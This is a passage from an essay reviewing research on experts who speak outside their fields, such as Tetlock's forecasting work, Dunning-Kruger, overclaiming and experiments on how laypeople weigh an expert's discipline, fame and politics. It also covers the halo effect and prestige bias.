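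If an expert on Canada can forecast Russian politics as well as an expert on Russia can, it is mostly because the specialist's extra knowledge doesn't help him much. Chance plays a large part in politics, and forecasters rarely get the quick, clear feedback that lets a chess player learn from mistakes. On Ballantyne's definition the specialist may still be an expert, because someone can judge a field's evidence well even when that evidence is too poor to lead to the truth. But this doesn't make his forecasts reliable, so a listener should trust everyone's forecasts less, and the outsider's equal record doesn't support trespassing.

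The result also applies only to forecasting. A Russia specialist still knows far more than a dilettante about how the Russian government works, which Tetlock didn't test. The result doesn't imply that chemists can judge a cancer treatment as well as oncologists, who have randomized trials to learn from. Some knowledge clearly helped even in forecasting. The dilettantes were educated professionals who followed the news, and they did better than the undergraduates, but specializing beyond that level brought no improvement.

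### Whether experts know where their skill ends

Listeners could avoid most of these difficulties if experts reliably sounded less confident outside their field. Ballantyne doubts that they do, and uses the Dunning-Kruger effect to explain why. In Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original experiments, published in 1999, Cornell students took tests of grammar, logic and humour and then guessed how they had done compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognizing a right answer often takes the same knowledge as producing one, so people who lack it can't see their own mistakes.

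Critics have pointed out that a similar pattern can arise without any such double handicap. Suppose people's guesses about their own percentile correlate at only 0.3 with their true percentiles and are just as spread out. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile, 38 points below the middle, so their guesses would average only 0.3 × 38, or about 11, points below the middle, which is the 39th percentile. If everyone also adds 15 points to their guess, the bottom quarter will guess the 54th percentile, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will guess the 76th. The worst performers then look very overconfident and the best look modest, although everyone in this example has equally poor insight into their own skill.

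Gignac and Zajenkowski tested this in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020). They gave 929 people an intelligence test, asked them to rate their own intelligence, and used methods that allow for the problem. They found almost no sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately than high scorers. But Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), working with large samples, found that poor performers were somewhat worse at telling which of their answers were right. The effect may be real, but it is smaller than it appears in the famous graph, and Ballantyne overstates the evidence when he calls it well confirmed.

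Ballantyne's argument may not need the Dunning-Kruger effect. It is enough that people in general judge their own skill badly, and the effect's critics agree that they do. The effect is also an imperfect fit for trespassers, because Kruger and Dunning studied students who did badly on a test, while a trespasser is usually clever and successful, and has a long record of being right.

Research on overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist, bears more directly on confident people. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they found the invented terms, even after allowing for how much they actually knew. Warning people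 that some of the terms were fake didn't weaken the link. In another experiment, people given an easy geography quiz that made them feel knowledgeable were then more likely than others to claim familiarity with American towns that don't exist.

The quiz result is the most worrying one for anyone listening to experts, because it suggests that merely *feeling* like an expert makes people claim to know more than they do. But people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology, not about everything. A chemist who thinks she knows little about medicine may therefore be fairly unlikely to overclaim about it. The risk is greater once she has read enough to feel knowledgeable, as Pauling did after a few years of interest in vitamin C. Her confidence could then rise faster than her knowledge, and a listener could not tell from her tone.

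### What a listener can infer

A listener who can't rely on an expert's confidence still knows about the expert's success in her own field. How much that shows depends on how strongly ability in the two fields goes together. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that ability in each field follows a bell curve across the population, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*. Someone who is *z* standard deviations above average in one field should then, on average, be this far above average in the other:

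expected ability = *r* × *z*

An outsider who is 3 standard deviations above average in her own field is ahead of all but about one person in 700. If *r* is 0.3, her expected ability in the other field is 0.9 standard deviations above average, or about the 82nd percentile. If *r* is 0.6, it is 1.8, or about the 96th. Individuals vary around these averages with a standard deviation of √(1 – *r*²). Given this variation, the table shows how often she would beat a random layperson and a specialist who is 2 standard deviations above average in the other field.

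| | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's expected percentile | 82nd | 96th |
| Chance of beating a random layperson | 74% | 92% |
| Chance of beating the specialist | 12% | 40% |
| Chance of beating the specialist, after losing one standard deviation for missing evidence | 1% | 7% |

These numbers are illustrative. Scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, so *r* is unlikely to be zero, but nobody knows its value for skill in chemistry and skill in interpreting clinical trials. The bell curve is also a convenient assumption, and it is least reliable for people as unusual as Nobel laureates.

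Even so, the first three rows overstate the outsider's chances against the specialist. They cover only ability, and someone could have all the talent of a great oncologist without ever having studied cancer. The last row crudely corrects for this by subtracting one standard deviation, roughly what the chess masters gained from knowing their own openings, and the outsider's chances against the specialist fall almost to zero. Her chances against the layperson stay the same, since he hasn't studied the subject either.

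The model favors the outsider in other ways. It treats her success as an exact measure of her ability, when a prize also reflects luck, hard work and good colleagues. It also assumes she is picked at random from everyone at her level, whereas listeners hear from those who chose to speak. Some of those will have spoken up because they had read a lot about the subject, as Mele had on free will, and others because they felt sure of themselves without doing the reading.

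The second and third rows show why people can so easily defend the wrong adviser. A listener can say, correctly at either value of *r*, that a brilliant chemist probably understands colds better than most people do. But if a competent specialist is available, the listener should compare the chemist with the specialist, who usually understands colds better. The chemist also seems less likely to be right when she contradicts a whole profession instead of one member of it, because she must then have seen something that all of them missed.

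An outside expert's judgment is more useful when no specialist is available, when someone else has gathered the evidence, as Wineburg did for his historians, or when specialists have no real advantage, as with the forecasts Tetlock studied. Placing the specialist at +2 is also an assumption, since actual specialists vary, as some Dutch doctors' belief in homeopathy suggests.

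## Evidence that laypeople notice which expert is relevant

Listeners have to tell a specialist from a brilliant outsider before they can choose to follow the specialist. The jury that convicted Curtis Weeks may have missed the difference or ignored it. But in most experiments, people notice an expert's field and trust a relevant expert more, although this often changes their beliefs less than one might expect.

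### What children know about experts

Most people understand very little about how the things around them work. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes research in which people tried to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle. Some came up with only one or two of the right parts, and they often hadn't noticed the gaps until they tried. Keil thinks people manage anyway because they have a rough sense of who knows what. Scientists depend on this too, for instance when they use equipment they only partly understand.

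Children start to develop this sense early. In *Learning Who Knows What*, four- and five-year-olds directed about 70% of their questions to the more knowledgeable of two informants. That only required them to tell who knew more, whereas spotting a trespasser requires knowing which subjects each person knows about. Young children have some grasp of this too. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) cite work by Keil and others in which five-year-olds recognized that people's knowledge is organized around disciplines.

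But young children don't usually think of knowledge this way when they have an alternative. Danovitch and Keil (2004), in *Should You Ask a Fisherman or a Biologist?*, asked 256 children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 what else a knowledgeable person would be likely to know. A shared goal, a shared topic and a shared underlying principle each led to a different answer. The younger children chose by goal and topic, while the older ones chose by the principles underlying a discipline. A young child might therefore expect someone who knows how to catch fish to know how fish breathe, since both are about fish. An older child would be more likely to ask someone who knows how birds breathe.

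Adults can probably make the younger children's mistake too. Whether vitamin C prevents colds, like whether any other treatment works, is a question for people who run and interpret clinical trials. But vitamin C is a chemical and Pauling was a great chemist, so anyone who chose experts by topic would have thought he was the right person to ask.

### Matching topics to disciplines

In *Knowing Who Knows*, Bromme and Thomm (2016) tested how well adults identify the relevant experts for real science. Ninety-eight undergraduates in various subjects read texts adapted from articles in *Science* and *Nature*, on aspects of climate change and on physics topics such as X-rays. The students then judged which experts on a list, including a biologist, an earth scientist, an economist and a physicist, might have contributed to each text.

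To score these judgments, Bromme and Thomm used Scopus, a large database of scientific publications. They looked up the papers each original article cited and the subjects covered by the journals that published them. If an article cited a lot of earth science and hardly any economics, an earth scientist would count as highly relevant and an economist as much less so. The students' judgments correlated strongly with this measure for every text. Most of the students said they knew very little about the topics, and their judgments were accurate whether or not they knew much about science in general.

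So people can know which kind of expert to ask without knowing the answer, or even much about the subject. This counts against the argument in Plato's *Charmides* that only a doctor can recognize a doctor, at least when it comes to recognizing the right discipline. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, discussing the study in WAMC's *We May Not Need An Electorate Of Scientists*, thought it good news for democracy but had several reservations. University students probably know more science than most voters. In a public controversy, both sides usually have experts from a relevant field, so matching the field to the topic doesn't show whom to believe.

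The task was also easier than spotting most trespassers. Physics and biology are far apart, while Andrew Wakefield and the immunologists he contradicted all worked in medicine. And Bromme and Thomm asked the students directly which experts were relevant, a prompt that people reading the news don't get. That prompt could matter a great deal, as the hint did for Gick and Holyoak's students.

### Critics from another field

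Later experiments by Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, came closer to ordinary reading. Participants read 16 news items of about 50 words each, made to look like cuttings from an invented newspaper. Each item began with a real finding from *Nature* or *Science*, such as that northern black swifts fly higher on moonlit nights, and named the scientist who reported it. In the next sentence, someone else called the findings "debatable".

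The critic always had the same title and seniority as the scientist, but in half the items came from a different field. Professor Robert Sparks, for example, was "an evolutionary ecologist" in some versions of an item and "a microbiologist" in others. In half the items, the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that made weight-loss pills. Every participant read all 16 items, in a mixture of versions. After each item, they rated from 0 to 10 how trustworthy the original scientist was and how much they believed the claim.

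In all three experiments, readers trusted the original scientist more when the critic was from another field, as we would expect if they noticed the critic's field. The table gives the average ratings and the difference between them in standard deviations (*d*).

| | Psychology students (105) | International online sample (110) | Australian online sample (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the scientist, critic from the same field | 5.83 | 6.03 | 6.55 |
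| Trust in the scientist, critic from another field | 6.54 | 6.55 | 7.05 |
| *d* for trust | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Belief in the claim, critic from the same field | 5.54 | 5.94 | 6.37 |
| Belief in the claim, critic from another field | 6.19 | 6.24 | 6.83 |
| *d* for belief | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

These effects are small to moderate, but the versions differed only by a word or two in an item that people may have skimmed. The same pattern appeared in three samples, one of them drawn from 22 nationalities, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

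Participants also took a short test of scientific knowledge or, in the third experiment, scientific reasoning. In all three experiments, those with higher scores responded more to the critic's field when they rated the scientist's trustworthiness, and van Antwerpen and colleagues conclude that only these people were sensitive to it. This seems to conflict with Bromme and Thomm, whose students did well regardless of how much science they knew. Perhaps most people can say which field is relevant when asked, while people who know more science are more likely to think of it themselves. The evidence for this is mixed, though, because in two of the three samples the test scores made no clear difference to how the critic's field affected belief in the claim.

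People took less notice of vested interests. The students trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (6.32 against 6.05), but this made no overall difference to either rating in the other two samples.

The third experiment also asked how trustworthy the critic was, which bears more directly on trespassing. Critics from the right field averaged 5.52 and outsiders 3.39, a difference of 0.93 standard deviations. But readers trusted the original scientist only half a point more when the critic was an outsider. The larger difference in trust between critics calls for caution because this experiment also asked, for every item, whether the critic had the appropriate expertise to comment. After one or two items, anyone would have realized that the critic's field mattered. The question doesn't seem to have affected trust in the original scientist, since that effect was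 about the same in the second experiment, which didn't ask it.

None of the three experiments included a version without a critic, so they show that an outsider's objection lowers a scientist's rating less than an insider's does, but not whether it lowers the rating at all. If the Australians would have given the scientist 7.05 with no objection, they ignored the outsiders completely, which is roughly what one would want. If they would have given 8, an objection from a microbiologist with no background in the subject lowered the ecologist's rating by almost a point. Van Antwerpen and colleagues write that disagreement "even from questionable sources" can sway people's judgments. That may well be true, but establishing it would take a version without a critic.

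The experiments also didn't include a critic with no expertise, so we can't tell from them how much credit the microbiologist got just for being a professor. Authority transfer is the extension of trust earned in one field to claims in another. Measuring it requires at least three kinds of speaker: an expert in the right field, an expert in another field, and someone with no expertise. Authority has transferred only if listeners trust the expert from another field more than the person with no expertise.

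### Varying who makes the claim

Earlier experiments had mostly varied the person making a claim rather than the person disputing it. Van Antwerpen and colleagues cite four that manipulated the speaker's expertise, but three of these compared scientists with politicians, experts with laypeople, or speakers with and without a sign of expertise. The fourth, *Believing in Expertise* (Thon and Jucks, 2017), varied the expert's field. Thon and Jucks showed 127 people online health information from authors with either medical or non-medical credentials. Readers thought the medical authors had more expertise and found their information more credible, and they knew that the credentials had influenced them. They also found information less credible when the author used technical language, but without realizing it.

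A French experiment, reported in *Talk social sciences to me* (Plantec, Cloarec and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing authority transfer with all three speakers. The researchers gave a representative sample of 1,080 adults a newspaper opinion piece on a business topic and varied its supposed author. Some authors were economists, sociologists or management scholars, and others were practitioners, meaning people who worked in business or politics instead of studying it. The article broke off at a paywall, so the researchers could also ask whether people wanted to read on.

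Readers found the academics more credible than the practitioners only when the academics wrote about their own discipline. A later account, *Social Science Expertise Need Credible Engagement to Reach the Public* (Plantec, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), says that the academics' advantage "largely disappears" outside their discipline, and that smaller replications in Britain and Spain showed the same pattern. Writers who were both academics and practitioners tended to lose credibility, apparently because readers doubted their independence.

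This is good evidence that an academic title doesn't earn the same trust on every topic. But practitioners have some expertise too. A chief executive knows something about companies, so a sociologist who is trusted as much as one when she writes about corporate strategy may still be trusted more than she deserves.

In the second of three studies in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 498 people read short biographies of imaginary experts on six topics, from skincare to police brutality. The researchers varied several details of each biography independently to estimate each one's separate effect on trust. A degree in a relevant subject raised trust by 0.53 standard deviations, about as much as having studied the topic for longer (0.54) and more than recognition from other scientists (0.41). A degree from a famous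 university raised it by only 0.11, and a large social media following by 0.09.

People therefore gave most weight to the signs that philosophers such as Goldman recommend. But if an expert had a relevant degree, people also tended to think that the expert had studied the topic for longer and had gone to a better university, whatever the biography said. One exception to the general pattern was advice on the stock market, where being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance instead of classics. Perhaps this is sensible, since the money could be evidence of a good track record, but it could also be luck.

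### Noticing expertise and believing the claim

The German experiments in *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* (Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people can recognize an expert without being much more inclined to believe one. Participants read about an author and then read a text on preparing for natural disasters, which made the bold claim that nature-based measures alone were enough to prevent them. Some participants read that the author had a long academic career in the subject, while others read that the author had no academic background and had become interested after a flood in the author's home town.

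In the first study, with 203 people recruited mainly through a university mailing list, readers rated the academic's expertise at 5.97 on a seven-point scale and the other author's at 3.51. Their ratings of the text's credibility differed much less, at 4.85 and 4.47. In the second study, with 182 people from a more varied online sample, the gap in expertise ratings was similar (6.13 against 3.71), but readers found the text about equally credible whoever had written it.

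Ulsperger and colleagues suspected that some readers had counted experience of the flood as expertise. Their third study, with 206 people, therefore separated academic credentials from personal experience, which now included practical work on flood prevention. Academic credentials made the text more credible, but personal experience made no difference, with or without a doctorate. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the second study had failed to find the effect, and the third study also changed how it described the authors and used a different pool of participants.

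The small effects on belief may be reasonable. Everyone read the same text, and readers who judge it partly on its content should be influenced less by its author than readers who look only at the name. The bold claim about nature-based measures doesn't become much more plausible because a professor made it. The studies are also limited as evidence about trespassing, because the academic always worked in the relevant field. Readers may have been responding to the doctorate and not to its subject, in which case an astronomer with a doctorate might have persuaded them just as much.

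In a French study, *The impact of commentators' expertise and opinion in health communication*, Ciccione, Lakhlifi and colleagues told 1,984 people about an invented medical advance, either a vaccine against colon cancer or an X-ray test for the risk of a heart attack. A journalist, a doctor or the medical community as a whole then commented on it. The commentator's expertise affected how much people trusted the comment. But this study has the same limitation, because a journalist isn't an expert from a distant field, so it doesn't show how much people would have trusted a chemist.

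### Politics, missing labels and familiar names

Most of these experiments used topics that few people have strong feelings about. Van Antwerpen and colleagues chose neutral claims because political loyalties could have hidden any other effect. The third study by Güngör and colleagues shows how serious this problem is. They asked 1,776 Americans about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. Some read about a researcher with a medical degree and long experience of the subject, and others about one with a degree in mechanical engineering and less experience. The researcher supported abortion rights, opposed them, or had unknown views.

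People still trusted the medical researcher more than the engineer, but whether the researcher agreed with them affected their trust more than twice as much as the researcher's field did. They trusted an engineer who shared their views (5.05 on average) about as much as a medical researcher whose views they didn't know (4.92), and more than a medical researcher who disagreed with them (4.01). People on both sides of the abortion debate favored researchers who agreed with them to a similar extent. They also thought these researchers had a more relevant academic background. Someone who says a researcher is the right kind of expert may therefore sincerely believe it and still be reacting to the researcher's opinions.

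An American experiment on four public controversies found that people paid even less attention to the expert's field. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Rodrigo Reyes Cordova showed 1,054 adults claims about immigration, taxation, genetically modified food and climate change. Some versions named a particular kind of expert, such as a sociologist or an economist, some named only "a scientist", and some gave no source. Naming any expert made the claims seem somewhat more accurate overall, but the expert's field had no consistent effect. Conservatives found the claim about climate change more accurate when it came from an environmental scientist or an agricultural scientist than when it had no source. An agricultural scientist may know a fair amount about the climate, so this isn't a clear case of trespassing, but it suggests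 that on contested subjects people sometimes respond to the word "scientist" and pay little attention to the kind of scientist.

Participants in the experiments also got information that trespassers often leave out. Readers of van Antwerpen's news items could see that the critic was a microbiologist and compare him with a relevant scientist named in the same item. Readers couldn't tell from the cover of Pauling's book what his Nobel Prize was for, or from the title in Seitz's letter what his field was. Even an accurate label helps only if the listener understands it, and Levy doubts that novices can tell where one specialized field ends and the next begins.

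Nearly all the speakers in these studies were also strangers, described only by a line or two of biography. Readers had no prior affection for Professor Sparks, for example, and no experience of him being right. The trespassers who worry people tend to be well known, and research on celebrities and prestige suggests that this can make a large difference.

Familiarity doesn't always help the speaker, though. In 2020 the journal *Nature*, known for its science, endorsed Joe Biden for president. According to *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, learning of this made Donald Trump's supporters trust the journal less. It also made them slightly less likely to think that American scientists in general were well informed or unbiased, while Biden's supporters hardly changed their minds about scientists. An endorsement outside *Nature*'s expertise therefore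 lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal even on science, where it had special authority.

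## Evidence that fame and status carry credibility across fields

People who admire a speaker may not consider which field each new claim belongs to. Several lines of research suggest that a good opinion of a person on one subject can carry over to another, although some of the most quoted evidence is weaker than it looks.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to rate a person's other traits more highly because of one good trait. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who admired a man's physique tended to rate his intelligence and leadership highly too. Hoffman and Tan (2015), in *Biological, psychological and social processes that explain celebrities' influence*, apply the idea to celebrities' medical advice. They think the public takes success in acting or sport as a sign of much wider expertise.

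Success in one field can be a sign of ability in another, so inferring one trait from another isn't always a mistake. A listener makes a mistake by giving that sign too much weight, or by continuing to rely on it when better evidence is available. The first mistake is hard to demonstrate without knowing how strongly ability in the two fields is correlated, but an experimenter can test for the second.

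People seem to believe that much of expertise carries over between fields. Güngör and colleagues asked 208 Americans what they would look for in an expert on subjects such as nutrition or homelessness. The respondents put intelligence, moral character and public reputation ahead of a relevant degree. But in a follow-up experiment, a large social media following raised an expert's credibility very little, so people may give reputation less weight than they say they do.

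### Celebrities' medical advice

Hoffman and Tan collect several examples suggesting that celebrities can change what people do about their health. After the American journalist Katie Couric had a colonoscopy on television in 2000, a group of 400 endoscopists carried out 21% more colorectal cancer screenings the next month. Mammogram bookings in four Australian states rose by 40% after the singer Kylie Minogue learned she had breast cancer. In March 2009, when the reality television star Jade Goody died of cervical cancer, twice as many women in England had cervical screening as in March 2008.

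These figures measure behaviour, but they are poor evidence that people treat celebrities as medical authorities. Health services already offered all three tests, and Minogue and Goody were in the news because they were ill. A woman who books a mammogram after reading about Minogue may have needed only a reminder, and may be deferring to the doctors who recommend the test. The figures are also before-and-after comparisons, which don't rule out other causes. This matters more for another of the review's examples, the singer Carnie Wilson, who broadcast her gastric bypass live and then promoted the procedure. The number of Americans having the operation later rose from 19,000 to 100,000 a year, but a rise that large probably had other causes too.

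The actor Angelina Jolie's announcement that she had a gene mutation linked to breast cancer, and had undergone a preventive double mastectomy, led to a surge of interest in genetic testing. Hoffman and Tan suggest that many women may then have sought a test that was unsuitable for them, but the review's evidence shows only increased interest in testing, not that more women were tested.

A better sign of authority would be a celebrity persuading people to do something that doctors don't recommend. Sales of Airborne, a herbal cold remedy, soared after Oprah Winfrey promoted it on her television show, although there was no good evidence that it worked. But Hoffman and Tan give no sales figures, and the manufacturer was also citing what it called a placebo-controlled trial, so some buyers may have thought they were following the science, though the company behind the trial consisted of two men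 and employed no scientists or doctors. In a 2009 survey, 24% of American parents placed "some trust" in what celebrities said about vaccine safety, but the survey doesn't show whom those parents would believe if a celebrity and their child's doctor disagreed.

Hoffman and Tan go further and say that the public finds celebrities more credible than physicians. They illustrate this with endorsements, such as the actor Lauren Bacall promoting a drug for an eye disease because a friend of hers had the disease. Such cases show that drug companies expect celebrities to be persuasive, but they don't show that people would trust Bacall over an eye doctor. Some of the research in the review even suggests that celebrities are more persuasive within their own field. In one study, people were keener to buy a product, and remembered it better, when the celebrity shown with it had relevant expertise.

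### Political agreement and skill at sorting shapes

Controlled experiments on political agreement give clearer evidence that a good opinion of someone can distort judgments of their skill. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps", an invented category. Participants were supposed to learn the rule by trial and error, but there was no rule, so they could only guess. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four advisers. They believed the advisers were earlier participants, but all four were computer programs.

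Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and the other two on 20%. Within each pair, one adviser sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%. Participants then sorted more shapes, and for each one they chose which of two advisers to hear from. They expected a bonus for accuracy. Each adviser was on offer half the time, so a participant with no preference would have picked each one 25% of the time. The table gives the results of both experiments, which had 97 and 101 participants.

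| Adviser | Share of choices | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) | Participants switched when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same politics, 80% accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Same politics, 50% accurate | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

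In both experiments, people thought the like-minded adviser, who was only guessing, was better at sorting shapes than the accurate adviser who disagreed with them about politics. They also chose to hear from the guesser more often, but this difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment. Once people had heard the advice, however, the accurate adviser changed their minds at least as often as the guesser did.

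The design made politics easy to notice. In the learning stage, each adviser answered only 20 shape questions, so participants had to tell advisers who got about 16 right from those who got about 10. The like-minded advisers agreed with participants on about 16 of 20 political statements and the others on about four, a gap twice as large. Just before the choices began, the researchers also quizzed participants on which advisers were most like them and dropped those who did badly, more than a third of the people in each experiment. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much politics matters in ordinary life. But political views had nothing to do with skill at shapes, so they shouldn't have affected the competence ratings.

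Marks and colleagues attribute the result to the halo effect, in which people who like someone for sharing their politics also judge that person's other traits more favourably. It could also come from a rule of thumb that like-minded people are worth consulting. *Sincere or motivated?* (Zhang and Rand, 2023), a much larger study of 3,206 Americans, found evidence favouring a mistaken belief about whose advice is good over a dislike of listening to the other side. Participants rated how likely it was that non-political headlines were true, such as one about a cardiologist warning against the keto diet. They then saw a Trump voter's or a Biden voter's rating and could revise their own. The rating they saw always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so the advice was equally good whichever voter it came from.

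Democrats moved less towards advice from a Republican than towards advice from a Democrat, while Republicans responded about equally to both. Raising the top bonus for an accurate answer from one cent to ten dollars made no clear difference, which suggests that Democrats weren't resisting the advice just because they disliked agreeing with a Republican. They sincerely, and wrongly, thought that Democrats were better at the task. When they saw results suggesting that Republicans were good at it, they revised this opinion substantially.

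Zhang and Rand also point out a flaw in the earlier study's evidence on influence. Participants in that study chose whom to hear from, so those who listened to an adviser may already have been inclined to believe that adviser. This problem doesn't affect the competence ratings, which participants gave before choosing an adviser.

The two studies show that people can misjudge someone's competence because of an irrelevant trait, and that clear evidence of competence can correct the error. Neither study tests whether authority carries over from one field to another, because agreeing with someone about politics isn't a form of expertise.

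### The physicist and the guru

In 2020 Scott Atlas, a radiologist who advised the White House on COVID-19, said, "You're supposed to believe the science, and I'm telling you the science." Infectious disease experts and former colleagues at Stanford publicly accused him of misrepresenting it. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues open with this case in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (2022), then ask how much more credible the authority of science can make a meaningless statement.

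Researchers showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two short passages of nonsense, made with a website that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences. They attributed one passage to a spiritual authority, pictured as a man in robes against a starry purple background, and the other to an authority on particle physics, pictured as a man in an old-fashioned suit with a blackboard of equations. They varied which passage went with which man. On a seven-point scale, people rated the nonsense 0.70 points more credible when it came from the physicist, and he was rated more credible in every country. The gap was smaller among religious people, mainly because they found the guru more credible than less religious people did.

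About 76% of people rated the physicist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the scale, against 55% for the guru's. But the typical answer was the midpoint itself, which many people probably chose because they couldn't tell, so they were less gullible than these percentages might suggest. The midpoint is a reasonable answer for a sentence they didn't understand, since physicists do say true things that sound very strange.

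The study is less helpful about trespassing because the passages didn't belong to any field, so the physicist was neither inside his speciality nor clearly outside it. Nobody read the same nonsense attributed to an ordinary person, so the gap could reflect distrust of gurus as much as trust in physicists. In another experiment that Hoogeveen and colleagues mention, people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to someone famous, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, than when it was unattributed. But Aristotle was a philosopher and the Dalai Lama is a religious leader, so people would more or less expect profound-sounding remarks from either.

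None of these studies had a real, famous scientist speak both within and outside their speciality, so they can't show how much credibility a scientist's fame adds in another field.

### Why prestige might spread

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White suggest why people might heed successful outsiders. They argue that some people hunt or build boats much better than their neighbours, so a learner does well to copy the best of them. Skilled people have no particular reason to put up with learners, so learners offer them attention, favours and respect in exchange for the chance to watch closely. Prestige, on this view, is respect that people give freely, unlike the submission that a bully gets by force.

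Prestige bias is the tendency to learn from people whom others already copy, heed or admire. It is a shortcut for finding skilled people. A newcomer to a village may need years to find out who the best hunter is, but can see in a day whom everyone listens to. The shortcut works only if the people who gave the respect had some evidence of skill.

Henrich and Gil-White give two reasons why prestige can extend beyond the field where someone earned it. First, learners often can't tell which of a successful person's habits produced the success. A young hunter who doesn't know whether the best hunter owes his results to his arrows, his diet or his early starts may do best to copy all of them, and his opinions too. Second, some skills, such as solving problems or controlling one's emotions, are useful in many fields. But Henrich and Gil-White don't think all prestige spreads this way. A brilliant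 hockey player may win deference from hockey fans but none from someone with no interest in the game.

The second reason assumes that success in one field goes with success in others, which can be tested. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, add that observers need a fairly accurate idea of how closely two fields are related. They suggest that people may do well to follow generally admired thinkers on broad matters such as climate policy, which requires some understanding of politics and logistics as well as climate data. Climate policy is another of Ballantyne's hybridized questions, so a good generalist may understand more of it than a climate scientist does, but that doesn't make the generalist a good guide to the climate itself.

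Research outside the laboratory gives the theory mixed support. Studies of some small-scale societies have linked prestige to hunting skill. But among the Tsimane, an indigenous people in Bolivia, men whom others named as important knew no more than anyone else about medicinal plants, though they were more likely to hold a formal position. In volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and kayaking clubs, members' prestige was also unrelated to their scores on a trivia quiz, but was associated with being a team captain or secretary.

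Prestige can also grow without new evidence of skill. In ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026), a researcher describes a snowball effect in which people listen to someone because others do, which makes that person even more influential. Followers who only copied earlier ones add little evidence, and the earliest may have been judging something else, such as the person's work in chemistry.

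### Which kind of prestige people prefer

The best direct evidence comes from two online quizzes. The quizzes had 100 two-choice questions on four topics: world geography, art history, identifying languages and guessing which of two things is heavier. Participants played in groups of up to ten and had 15 seconds to answer each question themselves or ask to copy someone in the group. Anyone who scored above 85% won $20. The researchers measured each player's prestige by counting how often others had copied that player earlier in the quiz, so none of the prestige scores were made up.

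The first quiz in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) tested whether its 269 participants used prestige at all. They used it when it came from earlier copying based on players' scores and those scores were now hidden. When they could see the scores, they preferred them to prestige. They showed no particular preference for prestige that came from copying people at random. Participants therefore treated prestige as a substitute for evidence of success, much as the theory predicts.

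The second quiz, by Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, had 397 participants and tested whether the source of the prestige matters. In the first round, of 60 questions, participants who wanted to copy saw the other players' scores on that topic so far, and nearly always copied the highest scorer. In the second round, of 40 questions, the scores were hidden, and participants who wanted to copy had to choose between two kinds of information about the other players. The two options differed between groups. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people chose the more popular option, with the range of plausible values (an 89% interval) in brackets.

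| Information on offer | More popular option | How often people chose it | How often people copied at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige on the same topic, or on one other topic | Same topic | 95% (92–98%) | 18% |
| Prestige on all topics together, or on one other topic | All topics | 92% (87–96%) | 14% |
| Prestige on the same topic, or on all topics together | Same topic | 94% (90–97%) | 20% |
| Prestige on one other topic, or a random ID number | Other topic | 89% (79–95%) | 7% |

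People stuck on a question about art most wanted to know whom others had copied on art, and then whom others had copied overall. Prestige in geography ranked a distant third, but they still preferred it to a meaningless number.

This ranking was mostly sensible. Players' second-round art scores correlated at 0.71 with their first-round art scores, but at only 0.38 to 0.50 with their scores on the other three topics. Scores on one topic still helped predict scores on another, with correlations between different topics ranging from 0.29 to 0.55. The exception was geography, where first-round geography scores predicted second-round geography scores less well (0.47) than overall scores did (0.59), probably because the overall scores covered four times as many questions. Participants had no way of knowing this, since nobody told them the correlations or whether their own answers were right.

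When the only prestige people could go by came from another topic, they copied just 7% of the time, less than half as often as in most of the other groups. They may have trusted their own guesses more than the advice of someone who was good at something else. But the researchers tested this group later than the others, and it differed in other ways. Judging by its average scores, it got about 65% of the first-round questions right, against 74% or 75% in the other three groups, although everyone saw the same information in that round. The low rate of copying may be partly due to who happened to be in the group.

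### Credibility from elsewhere as a fallback

The quiz suggests that people prefer evidence from the right field and fall back on credibility from elsewhere when they can't see anything better. This may explain why people paid attention to an expert's field in one study and much less in another. Van Antwerpen's readers could compare each critic with a relevant scientist, and they trusted the outsiders much less. Hoogeveen's participants had only a photograph, a profession and a meaningless text to go on, so they used the profession. Someone who picked up Pauling's paperback in 1970 saw a Nobel Prize on the cover and had no specialist to compare him with.

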